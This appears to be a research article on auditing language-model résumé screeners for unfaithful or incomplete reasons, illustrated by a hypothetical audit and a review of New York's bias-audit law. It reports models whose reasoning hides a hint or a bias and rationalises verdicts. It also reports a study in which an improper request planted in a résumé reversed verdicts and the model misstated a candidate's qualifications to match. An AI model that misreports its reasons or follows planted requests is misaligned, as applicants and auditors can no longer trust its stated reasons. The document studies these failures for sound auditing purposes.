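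The job probably matters too. In Matton and colleagues' example, GPT-3.5 preferred whichever nursing candidate was a woman. Across a broad sample of entry-level jobs, however, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. An auditor who looked only for discrimination against women and minorities would have missed most of the gaps in American-style tests, and one who relied on those tests might look for bias in the wrong direction in Singapore. The safest course is to test for effects in both directions, on the employer's own jobs, and to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

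### Removing a weakness that the reasons cite

To test soundness, the tester starts from the stated reasons. The screener's stated reason for rejecting Adeyemi is limited leadership experience, so the tester edits her application to show five years in charge of ten people and runs it again. Suppose rejections fall from 92 in 100 runs to 90. With so few runs, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 6. A thousand runs of each version would narrow the range to about 2.5 points either side of the estimate. The tester can never prove that leadership has no effect at all, only that any effect is below the chosen minimum.

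It also helps to read the new explanations. Suppose the screener still rejects her just as often, now citing "limited cloud experience", and then cites something else once the tester adds that experience. It is probably fitting its reasons to the verdict, but she may instead have several real weaknesses, any of which would be enough to reject her. The tester can check by fixing them all at once. If she has no ordinary weakness left and the screener still rejects her, something other than those weaknesses is responsible.

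For a favourable verdict, the tester removes a strength instead, as Roy and colleagues did using an approach from Castleman and colleagues. Fifteen experts checked the edited résumés and agreed with the intended ordering 81% of the time on average. Even a careful edit may therefore weaken an application less than the tester assumes.

A soundness test should also record scores where possible. When Roy and colleagues' models gave scores, the effects of the required qualifications differed detectably in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model, compared with 15 when the models gave yes-or-no verdicts. A test that records only the verdict could therefore wrongly suggest that citing a qualification was unsound.

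In another experiment, Roy and colleagues kept the candidate's qualifications the same and added an improper request to change the verdict, either from a user or inside the résumé. The request reversed the verdict in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and all 93 had new faults in their justifications. These faults are not very surprising, because a reversed verdict on the same qualifications can hardly be consistent with both the résumé and the hiring rules. Still, one example shows a model misreporting a candidate's qualifications in a way that fits the changed verdict. When the request turned a rejection into a shortlisting, the model changed its assessment of the requirements from "not met" to "met".

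### Changing the verdict to fit the reasons

Luo and colleagues' remedy for incomplete reasons uses a second model to delete everything in the application that the screener's explanation doesn't cite as a reason. The screener then judges the shortened application in a fresh session, and this second verdict and explanation replace the first. In the nursing example, the screener finally chooses between two candidates whose gender isn't stated.

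Luo and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions with a planted hint about the answer, and on the stereotype questions from Turpin and colleagues. They used a slightly modified version of Matton and colleagues' calculation to measure the correlation between each factor's effect and how often the model cited it.

| Questions | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hints | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.87 |
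| Planted hints | Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Stereotypes | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Stereotypes | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Stereotypes | Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The improvement on the hint questions is large, but a planted hint is a separate sentence that is easy to delete. On the stereotype questions, which are closer to hiring, the gains were smaller and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. In Qwen3.5-27B, the method reduced the number of hidden factors from 12 to 6. Without the method, the model also cited 25 factors much more often than their effects warranted. These unsound reasons were more common than hidden factors, and the method doesn't directly address them. Combining it with another technique, which splits a question into parts and answers each separately, reduced the number of over-cited factors from 25 to 12.

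Luo and colleagues' guarantee of completeness holds only if the second model identifies and deletes the right factors and the screener credits the same factors in its second explanation as in its first. Qwen3.5-9B often did not meet the second condition. The method removed Qwen's original hidden factors, but about as many new ones appeared.

Deleting a factor may also leave clues to it elsewhere in the application. In a study by Tan and colleagues, models could identify a candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly from résumés without names, mainly from the languages listed. If the screener credits Adeyemi's languages as a strength, they stay in the application and may still indicate her background.

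Her name could affect the final verdict even after the method has deleted it. The application still includes the name when the screener writes its first explanation, and that explanation determines what the second model deletes. Suppose the explanation cites her nine years of experience under one name but only the employment gap under another. The screener would then judge two different shortened applications, neither of which includes a name, and might advance one and reject the other. To detect this, a tester would have to run matched pairs of original applications through the whole process.

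## How a bias can act through reasoning that never mentions it

A matched pair can show that a name changed a screener's verdicts, and a search of the reasoning can show that the model never mentioned the name. Neither test shows how the name affected the verdicts. The model may have reacted to the name directly, regardless of what it wrote. Or the name may have changed what the model wrote about the candidate's experience, which may then have changed the verdict.

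### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a screener advances Ruth Adeyemi's application in 40% of runs under her own name (name A) and in 50% under another name (name B). The *total effect* of the name is 10 percentage points. To separate the part of this effect that acts through the reasoning from the rest, a tester collects the reasoning that the screener wrote for name B and removes names, pronouns and any closing recommendation. The tester then inserts this text into runs with name A and makes the screener give its verdict immediately.

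If the model now advances 48%, changing the text alone was worth 8 points. That is the indirect effect. The remaining 2 points are the direct effect, because the runs at 48% and 50% use the same text and differ only in the name. If $r(n,t)$ is the rate of advancing for name $n$ after reasoning written for name $t$, then

$$\underbrace{r(B,B)-r(A,A)}_{\text{total: }10} \;=\; \underbrace{r(A,B)-r(A,A)}_{\text{indirect: }8} \;+\; \underbrace{r(B,B)-r(A,B)}_{\text{direct: }2}.$$

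The tester should also try the fourth combination, name B with the reasoning written for name A. If that gives 42%, changing the name changes the result by 2 points with either reasoning. If it gives 46%, changing the name changes the result by 6 points with name A's reasoning and 2 points with name B's, so there is no single direct effect. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that simple subtraction can mislead when two causes interact like this.

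Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) stated these ideas in general form and used hiring discrimination as one example. An American court had ruled in 1996 that the central question in such cases is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race, sex or similar characteristic had been different and everything else had been the same. Pearl reads this as a question about the characteristic's direct effect on the decision, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through qualifications. Measuring it exactly would require testing the same applicants under both conditions, which is rarely feasible with human decision-makers but easy with a language model.

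### Which sentences changed the verdict on a résumé

Macar and colleagues studied how bias can act through a model's written reasoning, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model decided whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT post, based on prompts from Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring bias. Each résumé appeared under four names, typical of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The researchers ran each prompt 100 times and kept eight résumés that got mixed decisions, with an average interview rate of 46%.

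They then generated 500 chains of thought for each résumé and name, and resampled once from every sentence. One resample reveals little about a single sentence, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the results. The effect of a group $C$ is the average change in the chance of an interview when the model writes one of its sentences:

$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\left[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\right].$$

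The table shows some of the larger effects.

| Sentence | Change in interview rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A reminder that the question is only whether to interview | +1.2 to +7.5, in all eight résumés |
| "He's managed teams, projects, and budgets" | +3.6 |
| "So maybe he's too senior" | −2.7 |
| "He's a Managing Member and CTO" | −3.4 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" | −5.9 |

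Macar and colleagues suggest that the reminder lowers the model's standards because an interview is a smaller commitment than a job offer. They also conclude that details unrelated to the job often count against a candidate, though the sentence about Spanish comes from only one résumé.

The smaller effects are hard to trust. "The candidate is John Smith", which has no bearing on suitability, changed the rate by between −2.6 and +1.5 points, depending on the résumé. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly *raised* the rate for four résumés, although Macar and colleagues list overqualification among the main reasons for a "no". Perhaps earlier sentences had already lowered the rate, and "maybe" was milder than what the model would otherwise have written next.

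To see how names affected the writing, Macar and colleagues compared the texts for Black women and White men, the two groups whose interview rates differed most. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women, the group that Karvonen and Marks had found such models favour. The correlation between a sentence's effect and the difference in its frequency was statistically significant but weak, at 0.25. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025), an earlier post about this research, reports that the candidate's ethnicity and gender affected how often the model wrote that someone was too senior for a mid-level role, and whether it then pointed out the value of seniority.

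Finally, Macar and colleagues estimated how much of the gap between the two groups these sentences could explain. For each résumé, they used a regression to predict the verdict from the candidate's group and which of 16 kinds of sentence appeared in the text. On average, 77.5% of the combined effect of ethnicity and gender passed through the sentences. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

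### Moving reasoning into a prompt without the hint

In another experiment, Macar and colleagues did move text between prompts. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose that answer. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.

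They then inserted the first sentence of that text into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and recorded its answers. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The hinted answer became more common as they inserted more text, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model rarely recognised the slant and backtracked.

Macar and colleagues use the term "nudged reasoning" for cases where hidden information slightly biases each of the many small choices a model makes as it writes, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

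The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the texts used were ones that had already ended in the hinted answer. Inserting more of any reasoning that leads to a wrong answer would probably make that answer more likely, even if no hint had prompted the reasoning. A good control would be texts in which the model reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The drop in uses of "Wait" is better evidence that the hint changed the writing.

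Nudged text is also hard to spot. In informal tests described in the earlier post, much stronger models often agreed with the flawed reasoning, even though they could easily answer correctly when shown the question alone.

### Nudged reasoning or rationalisation

The rival view is that such text is post-hoc rationalisation. Barez and colleagues describe a clear case from earlier research, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. An analysis of its internal computations showed that it had found the 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

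Models can also rationalise without a planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models both "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes gave plausible arguments for contradictory answers.

Qwen3-8B, the model from the résumé experiment, shows evidence of early influence. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested it and two other small models on multiple-choice questions with hints, using only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Before the model had written a word, a probe could predict whether it would switch to the hinted answer, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. This early probe distinguished switched answers from those the model would have given anyway about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading the complete reasoning.

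In one example with Qwen3-8B, another probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. The high accuracy at the end doesn't show that the model used the hint, because the hint was also easy to identify there when the model had not followed it. The pattern would still fit a model that doesn't use the hint while it writes its reasoning but does use it for the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes detect cause the answers.

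The best evidence for the other side comes from Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They used much the same swap as the Adeyemi example, with hints in place of names. They put reasoning written with a hint into a prompt without one, and the reverse, and measured the change in the probability of the hinted answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't appear to mention the hint. The indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect.

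The split depended on the kind of hint. A label that gave away the answer worked mostly by the direct route, while a subtler hint, a pattern of black squares marking the answers, worked mostly through the text. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, text written after the label made the hinted answer slightly *less* likely. So there is no reason to expect one fixed share for all biases, and a candidate's name could behave like either kind of hint. (The language model that checked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable, so some of the supposedly silent texts may have acknowledged it.)

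An indirect effect doesn't rule out rationalisation, though. A model that had already chosen an answer could write a persuasive argument for it, and that argument could change the answer in a second run that wasn't given the hint. The transplant experiments show that the text can change an answer, but not whether the model had already chosen its answer when it wrote the text in the original run.

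Macar and colleagues accept that their findings are partly consistent with post-hoc reasoning. They prefer to call the model's reasoning genuine but biased, partly because hints don't change the answer more than 80% of the time. That argument isn't very strong, since a model could ignore most hints and still rationalise the ones it follows.

Their résumé experiment provides a better argument. Each of the eight résumés got mixed verdicts across repeated runs of the same prompt, so the verdict wasn't settled before the writing began. But the model could still start with a mild preference, commit to a verdict after a few sentences, and then write text that only justifies it.

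### How far to trust the 77.5% figure

The 77.5% comes from a regression on finished texts, not from resampling or swapping. It shows which sentences accompany a "yes", so the figure can be high even if those sentences don't affect the decision.

Suppose the name affects the model's early leaning, which is favourable in 40% of runs for White men and 50% for Black women. When the leaning is favourable, the model always writes that the candidate's skills are relevant and recommends an interview. Otherwise it does neither. That sentence predicts the verdict perfectly, so the regression would attribute 100% of the name's effect to it. But deleting the sentence would not change the verdict, because the leaning produced both.

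*Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists the assumptions that exclude this possibility. No unmeasured factor may influence both the intermediate step and the outcome, and the original cause may not affect any factor that influences both. The experimenters assigned the names, but the model generated the sentences, so either assumption could be false here.

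Some sentences in the résumé data, such as "So maybe yes" and "Therefore, the answer is no", do little more than state the decision. If the 16 kinds of sentence in the regression included sentences like these, they would inflate the figure.

The figure could also be too low, because recording only whether 16 kinds of sentence appeared leaves out their order, their emphasis and most of their wording, all of which could carry some of the name's influence. The choice of method can also change the figure. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* notes that conventional regression and methods designed for causal questions can give different answers when the outcome is yes or no.

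The sample is also too small to estimate precisely what share of the gap passes through the text. With 500 runs per name, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 6 points between names in one résumé's interview rates. If the true gap is only 3 points, that share is a ratio of two very uncertain numbers. Averaging eight such ratios, three of them from résumés without a significant result, doesn't remove that uncertainty. Macar and colleagues also picked résumés with mixed verdicts, where the text had the most room to make a difference.

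It is also unclear how far the result applies to other models. Tan and colleagues found similar gaps between groups whether or not the model gave written reasons, so bias evidently doesn't need written reasoning, though it may still act through it when it is present. Newer models may also have less bias, through reasoning or otherwise. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found that demographic cues had no statistically significant effect on the scores or rankings from GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, but notes that this doesn't prove the models are unbiased.

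The 77.5% is therefore reasonable evidence that the candidate's name changed what Qwen3-8B wrote in ways that matched its verdicts, but poor evidence that making the text the same for everyone would remove about three-quarters of the bias.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Swapping whole texts between names, as in the example with Adeyemi, would replace the regression with a direct measurement. The tester could read the probability of "advance" from the model, as Zaman and Srivastava did with answers. This needs fewer runs than counting verdicts. But a persuasive rationalisation would still affect the verdict after the swap, so this test wouldn't settle the dispute.

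To do that, the tester has to break the link between the model's leaning and what it writes next:

1. Stop the model after a few sentences about Adeyemi and force a verdict, to measure its leaning at that point.
2. Resample the next sentence until the model has produced several favourable and several unfavourable ones.
3. Pick one of these at random, regardless of the leaning, and let the model finish.
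4. Repeat this at later points in the reasoning and under both names.

Suppose a model forced to give a verdict on a candidate after three sentences of reasoning chooses "advance" 30% of the time. If it goes on to advance her in 50% of runs with a favourable sentence and 20% with an unfavourable one, the sentence helps decide the verdict. The model's earlier leaning can't explain the difference, because the sentence was chosen at random. If both rates stay near 30%, and the model follows praise for her leadership by finding some other weakness, its reasoning is probably supporting a verdict it was already leaning towards.

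The reasoning may well produce the decision at first and only explain it later. On other tasks, models often commit to an answer well before they stop writing, so a name might influence the first few sentences and the rest might be rationalisation. Combining the random choices with how often each kind of sentence appears under the two names would then show how much of the name's effect passes through the part of the text that still affects the decision.

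### Separating qualifications from stand-ins for gender and race

Path analysis can also show which parts of an application carry a bias. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations from American population statistics, so education, experience, names and home states vary between groups roughly as they do among real workers. Four models scored the résumés as text and four as images, some with photographs, on a scale from 0 to 100.

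Yu and colleagues divide the effect of gender or race on the score into three parts. One passes through education and years of experience, which an employer might be able to defend as relevant to the job. Another passes through names and home states, which can stand in for gender or race. The rest is the direct effect. This follows earlier work, including *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), which defines discrimination as an effect along particular causal paths.

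When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored accountants' text résumés, for example, men scored 1.1 points higher. That gap was the sum of +2.0 points through qualifications, −6.2 through names and states, and +5.3 directly. In six of the 120 such analyses Yu and colleagues ran, significant direct and indirect effects cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have detected neither.

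The direct effects are harder to interpret. They were significant in 49 of the 80 analyses in which the résumés never stated the applicant's gender or race, so the influence must have come from something else in the résumé, most likely the name. Yu and colleagues sorted first names into broad categories such as "male-typical", and anything a particular name conveys beyond its category could show up as a direct effect. Few men have typically female names, so it is also hard to estimate the effects of gender and name separately, which may partly explain the large opposing figures for accountants.

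*PopResume* can't show whether any of these effects would pass through written reasoning, because it prompted the models to give only a score. Its "indirect" effects pass through the contents of the résumé, whereas the indirect effects that Macar and colleagues describe pass through the chain of thought. If Adeyemi's name leads a screener to call her experience "thin", the effect is indirect in both senses. If a screener rejects her for her employment gap, and women have more gaps, gender affects the verdict through her work history. Whether her work history then counts as a legitimate qualification or a stand-in for gender is a legal and moral question, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge their categories don't settle.

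## Auditing one screening system from start to finish

Ruth Adeyemi's rejection letter cites "limited leadership experience", but she cannot run the system that rejected her. The employer can run it, and the vendor may be able to inspect its internal workings. An audit should begin by establishing what access each party has, because that determines which of the four properties they can test.

| Who is testing | What they can do | What they can find out |
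|---|---|---|
| Applicant with one letter | Check the reason against her own résumé; ask for her data | Whether the reason misstates her application |
| Employer that can submit test applications | Screen identical copies and matched pairs | Completeness and soundness of the reasons it sees; whether identical copies get different verdicts |
| Vendor that rents its model | Also change the prompt, and sometimes interrupt or continue the reasoning | Also some evidence on pre-commitment and text dependence |
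| Vendor or regulator with the model's weights and full traces | Also resample freely, probe and steer | All four properties |

Adeyemi could run her own test by applying again with the shop job on her résumé, but one result would tell her very little. If the system rejects her in 70% of runs whatever she writes about leadership, there is a 21% chance that it rejects the first version and advances the second.

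### Setting up the test

The auditor first needs to know which component produces the verdict, whether the model writes its reasons before or after the verdict, whether there is a hidden trace, and what writes the sentence in the letter. If all the reasoning text comes after the verdict, the auditor can spend the whole budget on testing completeness and soundness.

The auditor next reproduces the live system, including its prompt, job description and cut-off. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for deployment as a property of this whole configuration, not of the model alone. They found that the score cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no verdicts ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A score of 65 would therefore mean "shortlist" from MiniMax-M3 but "reject" from the other two.

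The order of applications matters too if the system compares candidates. All four of Roy and colleagues' models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that five other models slightly favoured whichever candidate came first in a list of four. An auditor can't assume which position a system favours and should rotate the order.

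An auditor can make the test applications the way Castleman and colleagues did. They collected 186 job descriptions from live advertisements and had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications for each job. They then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. They used two models to write the résumés, in case a screener favours text from its own model. They checked 80 pairs by hand and threw out four that contained mistakes.

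An employer can do the same with its own job description. It should choose résumés because their qualifications are borderline, not because the system has given them mixed verdicts. Choosing only résumés with mixed verdicts would exclude every case in which the model's decision was fixed before it generated its reasons.

Before changing anything, the auditor has to measure how much the verdict and any score vary when the same résumé is run repeatedly. Roy and colleagues ran each résumé 20 times at temperature 0, which makes the model choose the most probable token at every step. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that even this setting doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Twenty runs can also leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points on a rejection rate, compared with 10 for a hundred runs. The audit should use the same temperature as the live system.

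Vohra and Ravikiran's study also shows how an audit's design can make its results misleading. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. When they presented one application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four copies equally every time. Asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually described a test of fairness or bias. They may have tied the copies because they detected a test, or simply because they detected that the applications were otherwise the same, since they also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Either way, the ties don't show how a model treats applicants who arrive one at a time, so the auditor should submit each version separately.

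They also planted disparities of known size in their triage data to see whether their method would find them. It measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Auditors who find no effect should report the smallest effect they could have found.

### The audit of Adeyemi's rejection

Suppose the system that rejected Adeyemi works as follows (all the numbers are invented). A language model writes an assessment of about ten sentences and then a score out of 100. Ordinary code rejects everyone who scores below 70. A second model summarizes the assessment in one line, and the employer sees only that line and the verdict. The vendor hosts the models on its own servers, so it can run any test. The vendor and employer agree to ignore effects smaller than five percentage points.

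The vendor screens Adeyemi's original application 500 times, and then screens each edited version 500 times.

| Version | Rejection rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original application | 84% | 64.0 |
| Original application, no written assessment | 58% | 68.8 |
| Employment gap closed | 63% | 68.0 |
| Five years leading ten people | 71% | 66.7 |
| Gap closed and leadership increased | 45% | 70.7 |
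| Different name | 82% | 64.5 |

The margin of error on the difference between any two of these rejection rates is about five or six points.

The original application advances in 16% of runs, so rejection wasn't fixed before the model began to write. The second row also supports this, because the model rejects her much less often without the assessment. The vendor also trains a probe on 400 other applications, but it predicts their rejection rates barely better than a simple formula based on experience and skills.

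To test whether the verdict depends on the written assessment, the vendor has the model repeatedly regenerate the text, starting from the sentence that calls the applicant's leadership experience limited. The model rejects her in 93% of runs that keep this criticism and in 48% of runs that leave it out entirely. Excluding runs that drop the criticism but return to it later may exaggerate the difference, but probably not by the full 45 points. What the model writes about leadership therefore helps determine its verdict.

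The vendor then looks for missing factors. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes 20, including the employment gap. The vendor can't remove the fourteen-month gap without changing something else about her career. Extending an earlier job adds experience, while moving her earlier jobs forward makes her career shorter. The vendor tries both and gets rejection rates of 63% and 64%. It also tries keeping the gap and adding fourteen months to the start of her career, which gives 83%. The gap itself therefore seems to account for about 21 points.

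Only four of the 500 original assessments cite the gap as a reason, and the one-line summary never does. The stated reasons are incomplete.

Most of the gap's effect on the decision comes through the assessment. When the vendor removes any references to dates from the assessments written for the version without a gap and inserts them into runs on the original application, the rejection rate falls from 84% to 67%. The model criticises her leadership in 80% of assessments when the gap is there and in 40% when it isn't. Both versions describe the same two years managing three people, so the fourteen-month gap apparently makes the model judge that experience more harshly.

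Leadership experience also has its own effect on the decision. Increasing it lowers the rejection rate by 13 points, so the reason in the letter is sound.

The result for her name is inconclusive. The estimated effect is two points, but within the margin of error it could be more than five. Across the 400 other applications, with several names for each group, changing the name moves the rejection rate by only 0.6 points on average. That is reassuring about the system in general, but it doesn't rule out an effect on her. Using several names matters because, as Vohra and Ravikiran note, names also suggest social class.

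Adeyemi's case therefore shows no sign that the screener had decided before writing its reasons, and the decision clearly depended on what it wrote. The reasons were incomplete, though one was sound. The pattern is the same as when an applicant's name skews the reasoning, except that here the employment gap skewed it.

The other 400 applications show that the employer can't generalise very far. In 130 of them, the system gives the same verdict in all 50 runs with an assessment and all 50 without, so it may well settle those verdicts early. It rejects 240 of the 400 in most runs. Fixing the weakness named in the summary raises the average score by at least three points in 168 of these, but not in the other 72. If those figures hold for real applicants, about three in ten rejection letters cite a weakness that made little or no difference. Eighty applications have a long employment gap. Closing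 the gap raises the score by at least three points in 60 of them, but the summary mentions it in only two.

### What the employer can truthfully say

The employer could now write to Adeyemi: "Your limited leadership experience counted against you, but the fourteen-month gap in your employment history counted against you more. Our first letter should have mentioned the gap." It shouldn't tell her that either factor alone decided the result, since she would probably still have been rejected if only one had been different. It should also admit that the same application would have advanced about one time in six, which is a strong reason to have a person look at it again.

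Other results would permit different statements.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion | What the employer may say |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the text changes the verdict; the cited factors matter; no other factor above the minimum turns up | The reasons help produce the verdict and explain it well | These factors counted against you, and the written assessment contributed to the result |
| Changing the text changes the verdict; the cited factors matter, but so does an uncited one | The reasons help produce the verdict but are incomplete | All the factors that mattered, including the uncited one |
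| The verdict is the same with and without reasoning; fixing the cited weakness reverses it | The verdict was probably settled early, but the reason is accurate | This weakness decided the result; nothing about the written reasoning having produced it |
| The verdict is the same with and without reasoning; fixing the cited weakness does nothing; changing an uncited factor reverses the verdict | The reason is a rationalisation | The first reason was wrong, and this other factor decided the result |
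| Fixing one cited weakness does nothing, but fixing two reverses the verdict | The weaknesses act together | These weaknesses together led to the rejection |
| Sentences inserted by hand change the verdict, but the model's own alternatives don't | The model can follow planted text; its usual reasoning may not matter | Only what the tests on the application itself support |
| Identical copies differ as much as edited ones | Inconclusive | The result was unstable, and a person will review the application |
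| No tested factor matters, cited or uncited | Inconclusive; the real factor may be one nobody proposed | The employer doesn't know why the system rejected the application |

Few employers would want to send the last of these statements, but an employer that can't find the reason for a rejection can still reverse it.

### Where an audit can go wrong

In the invented audit, the vendor can read every assessment. If it had built its product on a model whose developer hides the trace, it could have tested only the visible text. Matched pairs would still have shown that the stated reasons left out the gap, because they require only the application, the verdict and the stated reasons. But the vendor couldn't have shown that the gap affected the verdict through criticism of her leadership. It also couldn't have told whether the trace discussed the gap and the summary omitted it, in which case the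 vendor would need to improve the summary rather than the screener.

Any update can also make the findings obsolete. Roy and colleagues warn that a change to the model, prompt, interface, screening rules or permissions can alter the behaviour on which an employer based its decision to deploy. A simple precaution is to keep 40 test applications and run each one 20 times after every announced update, and also every month in case the vendor makes changes without announcing them. Those 800 runs would detect a change of about five points in the average rejection rate. They could miss a change that helps some applicants and hurts others, so the auditor should also check each application's average score.

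Results may not carry over to another job or even to another version of the same prompt. Karvonen and Marks found gaps between groups that appeared only after they added details about the employer. Vohra and Ravikiran initially seemed to find that rewording the instructions reversed a racial difference. But the two groups had accidentally been given different applications, and the effect disappeared when they compared the same ones. An auditor who tests a subset to save money should check that every group in it has the same mix of applications.

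Deciding whether a model cited a factor is difficult. Arcuschin and colleagues compared eight language models' labels for 100 responses with labels from people. The best two models agreed with the people 90% of the time, and the one used in the main study agreed 84% of the time. That model tended to report a citation where people saw none, often because it counted a mention of a factor as a reason. In Adeyemi's audit, a judge like this might flag 45 of the 500 assessments for citing the gap, when 41 of those only list her dates of employment. The vendor would have to read the flagged assessments to find this out.

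The judge can miss an omission. If a screener routinely lists every date in a résumé, the judge could count this as disclosing an employment gap, even if the screener never gives the gap as a reason. For any factor that affects the verdict, someone should read a sample of the assessments, including some that the judge didn't flag.

Apart from resampling, the computing for this audit is inexpensive. At one US cent per run, the roughly 5,500 runs for Adeyemi's application would cost about $55, and the roughly 76,000 for the other 400 applications about $760. Resampling ten sentences 100 times each for all 400 would add 400,000 continuations and $4,000, so it would make sense for the vendor to resample only a few disputed cases. The vendor could also stop testing a factor once the answer is clear. This saved Arcuschin and colleagues about a third of their model calls, though they still used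 between 766 and 2,500 inputs per factor. Staff time to build believable applications and read the results would probably cost more than the computing.

### What New York City's bias audits measure

An employer may already have paid for an audit that addresses none of these questions. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) allows employers to screen candidates in the city with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

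New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* specify the minimum calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor works out the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Dividing a group's rate by that of the most selected group gives its *impact ratio*. In the city's own example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women:

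$$\text{impact ratio for women} = \frac{555/1181}{667/1390} \approx 0.979.$$

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. None of the required calculations concerns the tool's reasons. *Null Compliance* (2024) avoids the term "bias audit" because the law requires auditors to measure only one kind of bias, disparate impact, and only by race and gender.

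Adeyemi's system could do well on this measure. Suppose it would advance half of all men and half of all women if it ignored employment gaps, but a long gap lowers anyone's chance by 21 percentage points. If 20% of women and 10% of men have such a gap, the system advances 45.8% of women and 47.9% of men. The impact ratio is 0.956, far above 0.8, the level below which American regulators have traditionally suspected a problem. The audit would not show that a long gap lowers an applicant's chance, or that the letters fail to mention it.

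The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law doesn't require an employer to take any specific action after a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors must use records of real candidates, and may use test data only when there are too few records for a statistically significant audit. Castleman and colleagues present their constructed résumés as a way to audit under laws like this one, but under DCWP's guidance those résumés could usually only supplement the required figures.

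The law comes closest to requiring reasons in its rule on notice. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city which job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough for job applicants. Adeyemi might learn from it that the system considers leadership, but not what led to her rejection. The August draft of Colorado's rules came much closer to the subject of this audit, because it would have required employers to give the principal reasons for a rejection.

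Even New York's limited requirements have been hard to enforce. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

### A proposed tool for recruiters

In *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026) propose Causal Auditor, an interface that would make some of the more technical tests available to recruiters. They present it as a speculative design, and nobody has built it.

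Their example is close to Adeyemi's case. A reviewer selects the sentence "The candidate demonstrates limited leadership potential." The interface shows which part of the résumé influenced that sentence and which internal features were involved, such as those for management experience, prestigious institutions or employment gaps. The reviewer can then compare two matched résumés, see where the model's internal processing diverges, swap a concept from one run into the other and check whether the assessment changes. The interface records each test and other possible explanations so someone else can review the work.

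The swap is the most valuable part of the design because it tests whether a feature affects the verdict. The earlier displays could easily persuade a busy recruiter too soon, because an active feature may have had no influence on the verdict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also note that one concept may be spread over several features, that steering can have unintended side effects, and that tools for translating activations into words may produce false descriptions. A recruiter checking whether the screener made up its reasons could therefore be given another made-up explanation.

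A vendor that rents its model normally couldn't offer the interface, and a single comparison wouldn't show how often the verdict changes when the same application is rerun. For Adeyemi's application, the tool might have led the vendor to the employment gap sooner than a list of 20 possible factors did. The vendor would still have needed hundreds of runs with and without the gap to find out how much it mattered.
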